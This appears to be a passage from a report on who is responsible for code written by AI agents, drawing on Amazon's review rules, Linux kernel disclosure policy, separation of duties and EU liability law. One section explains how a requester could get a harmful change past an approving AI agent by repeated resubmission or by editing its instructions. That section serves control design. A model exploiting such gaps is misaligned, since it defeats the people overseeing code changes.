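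A rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes also gives junior engineers a reason not to mention that they used AI, which would make the records a company needs for tracing incidents less complete. The rule might not have prevented the one March incident that Amazon linked to AI, because the engineer was following an AI tool's advice, which people may not consider an AI-assisted change.

The reported 90-day reset is easier to sustain because it covers a fixed list of systems and has an end date. It also matches Amazon's wider policy in its revised guideline for software engineers, which emphasizes outcomes over the choice of tools (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). A second review may add little, though, if each reviewer is less careful because of the other, as people can be when an AI reviewer has already read the code.

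Senior approval is most likely to last for rare and dangerous actions, such as giving an agent access to a production system or deleting stored data. Amazon's peer review for production access fits this description better than a rule covering every AI-assisted change would. For ordinary changes to critical code, a company could require a second reviewer for 90 days and count the serious faults that only the second reviewer finds. If 2,000 extra reviews take 500 hours and expose five such faults, each fault took 100 hours to find. That could easily be worthwhile for an online shop's checkout, but probably not for its help pages.

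## Assigning responsibility for agent-written code

When the online shop charged 400 customers twice, its investigation found that several checks had missed the fault. Somebody still has to answer for the change, which can mean explaining it, repairing it or paying for the harm. These duties can fall on different people. The engineer who asked for the code may be the best person to explain it, but the shop has to refund the customers.

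### Who could have known, and who could have stopped it

It's unfair to blame people for a fault they couldn't have known about or couldn't have stopped. The table shows who could have known about the double charge and who could have stopped it.

| Party | Could it have known? | Could it have stopped the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who gave the agent the task | yes, the AI reviewer had asked about slow replies | yes, by following up the comment |
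| Person who keeps the list of payment code | knew the risk in general, but not this fault | yes, by listing the file |
| Team that runs the payment service | only after release | no, but an alert would have limited the damage |
| Manager who set the output target | not this fault, but could see reviews getting thinner | only by allowing more time |
| The shop as a company | yes, through its staff | yes, it controls everything above |
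| Supplier of the coding agent | knew that agents make such mistakes | no, it never saw the change |

The engineer looks most responsible, because they dismissed the right question from the AI reviewer. But if the reviewer had raised 30 false alarms that week, the engineer's mistake would be easier to understand, and whoever chose and tuned the reviewer would share responsibility.

Nobody approved this change, because the file was missing from the list of payment code. The person who maintains that list therefore has roughly the responsibility an approver normally would. If someone had approved the change, their responsibility would depend on their working conditions. An approver with half an hour and a written plan could have found the fault, but one who reached it as the fortieth change of the day would have had little chance of doing so, despite having the power to reject the change.

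### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Much of the blame fell on the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. She points out that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, so the crew had to take over in the conditions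 they were least prepared for.

A reviewer of agent-written code can end up in the same position. Amazon's reported senior sign-off rule could have had this effect, because after an outage the company could point to the senior engineer's approval and leave its targets and staffing unchanged.

One argument for naming an owner for agent-written code is that responsibility is harder to assign without one. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands": when many people contribute to a piece of software, each can plausibly blame someone else for a failure. She also warned that people use the computer itself as a scapegoat. Agents add to both problems. If the requester assumed that the reviewer would check the code, and the reviewer assumed that the tests had checked it, nobody may repair it when there is no named owner.

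Both arguments are sound, and a company can satisfy both by giving the owner of a change enough time to examine it, the authority to refuse it and a way to switch it off after release. The company can check whether that authority exists by counting how often owners have delayed or refused a change against a manager's wishes. If no owner has done so over thousands of changes, they may not have that authority in practice.

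### Amazon's guideline on outcomes

The metrics managers ask for affect how much control engineers have. In the October 2026 memo that accompanied Amazon's revised guideline, Terkowitz calls counts of tokens, AI adoption, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. Terkowitz argues that engineers should instead be judged, as far as possible, by their long-term effect on customers, the business and their teams.

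According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), employees had already gamed a poor measure by running agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial internal leaderboard, which Amazon closed in May. Amazon's memo also allows engineers to report that AI doesn't help with a piece of work, which it calls "a finding, not a failing". An engineer who can refuse to use an agent has more control over the result, so it is fairer to hold them responsible for it.

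Under the guideline, managers should also have used AI tools for production work themselves and be able to describe one task where the tools helped and one where they didn't, according to Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026). Managers won't learn about a particular fault this way, but it will be harder for them to claim they don't know how agents usually fail.

Amazon still uses the old numbers. Terkowitz writes that they correlate well with useful output, and managers are told to look at the teams that use AI least and most. The correlation could partly reflect stronger teams adopting the tools first. He also acknowledges that long-term outcomes appear late and are hard to separate from other trends. This makes it hard to assign responsibility, since an engineer may have been promoted for a year of fast work by the time its faults appear. The guideline covers how Amazon judges engineers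 over time, so a company that copies it still needs a rule for who is responsible for each change.

### Authorship and disclosure in open source

Open-source projects have written more explicit rules, partly because they accept code from strangers. The best-known are those of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone who submits a change adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's license.

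The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An agent that finds a bug must write and test a fix, state anything it couldn't test, and let a person submit it. A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, adds that people must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

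Elish's objection has less force here than inside a company, because kernel contributors usually choose whether to use an agent and when to submit its work, with no manager waiting for them to clear a queue. But many are paid by companies with deadlines, and the same rule applies to them.

Disclosure has been much harder to enforce than responsibility. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Linux maintainers agreed in late 2025 that people should disclose their tools, and the written policy arrived with Linux 7.0. The first version called for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and its model version. In July 2026, Brauner shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (*coding-assistants*, 2026), arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave maintainers little information.

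Other developers wanted to remove the tag. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected on the Linux kernel mailing list that it was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the upcoming version carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it.

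If most people omit the tag for AI-assisted commits, its absence can mislead a maintainer into reviewing a commit less carefully. If AI had helped with 30% of commits and only a third of those carried the tag, more than one in five untagged commits (20 of every 90) would also involve AI.

The current kernel document no longer calls for the tag. The guidelines still call for contributors to use the change's description or cover letter to describe which tools they used, what they asked for, which parts the tools produced and how they tested the result. This is enough for the maintainers in the same July discussion who wanted the information only to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, but it is less useful to later investigators. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-generated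 code introduced them. The objection is fair, although a tag on 10% of commits wouldn't have answered that question either.

Other projects have different rules. Gentoo, a version of Linux, bans AI-generated contributions, and the operating system NetBSD requires prior written approval for them. Most projects with a policy are more permissive. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

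Reviewers also care about who will maintain the code after the merge. In Rahman's survey, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence that a known human would maintain agent-written code before they would review it, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Such a statement takes little effort to write, so it's better evidence when the owner has also answered questions about the code.

Companies run their coding agents themselves, so their systems can automatically record which agent wrote a change. The Linux kernel relies on contributors to type a tag, and the failure of that tag is a reason for companies to automate theirs.

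### When one agent writes and another approves

Auditors have long applied a rule called separation of duties, which says that no one person can both make and approve a change to a system that handles money. The rule is mainly meant to prevent fraud. The shop's engineer could send a cent from every order to a private account only if a second person missed the theft or joined in.

For companies listed in the United States, the rule that someone other than the author must review code follows indirectly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. It doesn't mention code review, but auditors testing those controls look at who can change financial software. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, explicitly requires that when people review custom code by hand, the reviewer is not the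 author and management approves the code before release.

These rules assume that the author is a person. If the engineer who instructed an agent also approves its change, the records show two names for one person's work. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in May 2025, it prevented this by not letting developers approve pull requests they had asked the agent to make. GitHub's rule treats the agent as the developer's tool, which is right for any company that relies on separation of duties.

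Approval by a second agent doesn't by itself restore the separation. An agent has no career or conscience to make it refuse, and the person who asked for the change may also be able to edit the approving agent's instructions. That person could also keep resubmitting the change. If the approving agent wrongly passes a particular harmful change 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will pass. The company should log every attempt and send a change to a person after a few rejections.

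An auditor could ask whether any one person can get code into production alone. The company would list everyone who can give the agent tasks, change the approving agent's instructions, edit the list of protected files or override the merge system. If one person can do all four, the approval gives little protection against fraud, even if the approving agent is excellent at finding bugs. That may be acceptable for ordinary code. For financial systems, a second person should approve changes, which is why Meta excludes code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley from automatic approval.

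When agents approve changes, a person should answer for the policy the agents apply. Ona's rule about who approves edits to the reviewer's criteria is a published example. The person responsible can't know about every fault, but can narrow what the agents may approve.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not anyone was careless, so customers who suffer harm don't need to find the responsible engineer. It explicitly covers software, including software used online. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

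The injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A company can't avoid liability by showing that an agent wrote the code or that three reviewers approved it. It has a defense if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That defense doesn't cover a payment fault that a test with a slow reply would have exposed.

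However, people can claim under the directive only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If the shop's phone app erased a customer's photographs, the customer might have a claim. The double charges wouldn't qualify, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and customers would rely on other law to get their money back. A business in PocketOS's position couldn't use the directive to claim for lost bookings either.

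Records matter more under the new rules. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company that has deleted its review history may therefore be in a weaker position than one whose records show an honest mistake.

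The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements that apply before anyone suffers harm. It covers products with digital elements, meaning software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. The shop's phone app is probably covered, but an ordinary website isn't. Manufacturers must assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, check third-party components, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period of normally at least five years. They must also keep a list of the software's components, which would help them find a malicious package an agent had installed.

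| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: products placed on the market after this date |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties |

The reporting duty already applies, even to products sold before the act. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A manufacturer that spends the first day finding out which team owns the code will miss the first deadline. Manufacturers that break the act's main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

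Neither law has a separate rule for agent-written code. The directive can make the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, but it is unclear whether a coding agent's supplier counts as a component manufacturer. An agent is itself software, yet the directive's preamble excludes "mere source code" from what counts as a product, and the agent delivers source code. Until courts decide, a company should assume that it alone will be liable to its customers.

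### What suppliers accept

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms in 2025 also left customers to judge whether the output was suitable for their purpose, and limited most liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both companies promised, with exceptions, to defend business customers against claims that output infringed intellectual property, but that promise didn't cover bugs, such as code that charges people twice.

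Suppose the shop pays €12,000 a year for its agent, and the double charges cost it €30,000 in staff time and compensation. Even if the shop proved that the supplier broke the contract, it could recover at most €12,000 under a cap like this. It would probably recover nothing, because the supplier never promised faultless code. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, and any company should read the current terms before relying on them.

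This allocation is partly reasonable, because the supplier can't see the shop's payment rules or stop a particular merge. But only the supplier can correct a mistake that its model makes for thousands of customers, and a liability cap weakens its financial reason to do so. The directive prevents companies from using contract terms to limit what they owe to an injured person, but leaves businesses largely free to divide the cost among themselves.

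### A record for each change

A company can make most of these questions answerable by attaching a short record to every change. For the repair to the shop's payment code, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | the engineer who gave the task, with the request and approved plan | code host |
| Agent and version | agent, model version and version of its standing instructions | system that starts the agent |
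| Checks passed | tests, security scan and AI review, with dismissed comments and earlier failed attempts | continuous integration |
| Approver | a second payments engineer | code host |
| Owner in operation | payments team, with its current lead | staff directory |

The company's own systems should record who requested and approved each change, and neither the agent nor the requester should be able to edit that record afterwards. If an agent approved the change, the approver field should contain the version of the agent's policy and the name of the person responsible for that policy, rather than just "Approved by AI", so that an investigator has someone to ask.

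The dismissed comments are worth including because, in the double-charge incident, they were the only evidence that anyone could have known about the fault. They also show whether the engineer was ignoring one good warning or sorting through dozens of bad ones.

A team should own each change once it is in production, since people change jobs, but the record should always lead to one person who can be reached. That person must accept the role before the merge and be able to roll the change back without asking the requester. If no team will accept a change, the company shouldn't release it.

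The short record takes little space, so a company can easily keep it for ten years, the usual limit for bringing a claim under the directive. Full agent logs take more space and may contain customers' data, so a company might keep those for a year and preserve them longer after an incident. The company could test its records each quarter by picking 20 merged changes, including a few old ones, and trying to reach each owner. This would identify owners who have left the company or have never heard of the change, and replacing them is much easier before an outage than during one.
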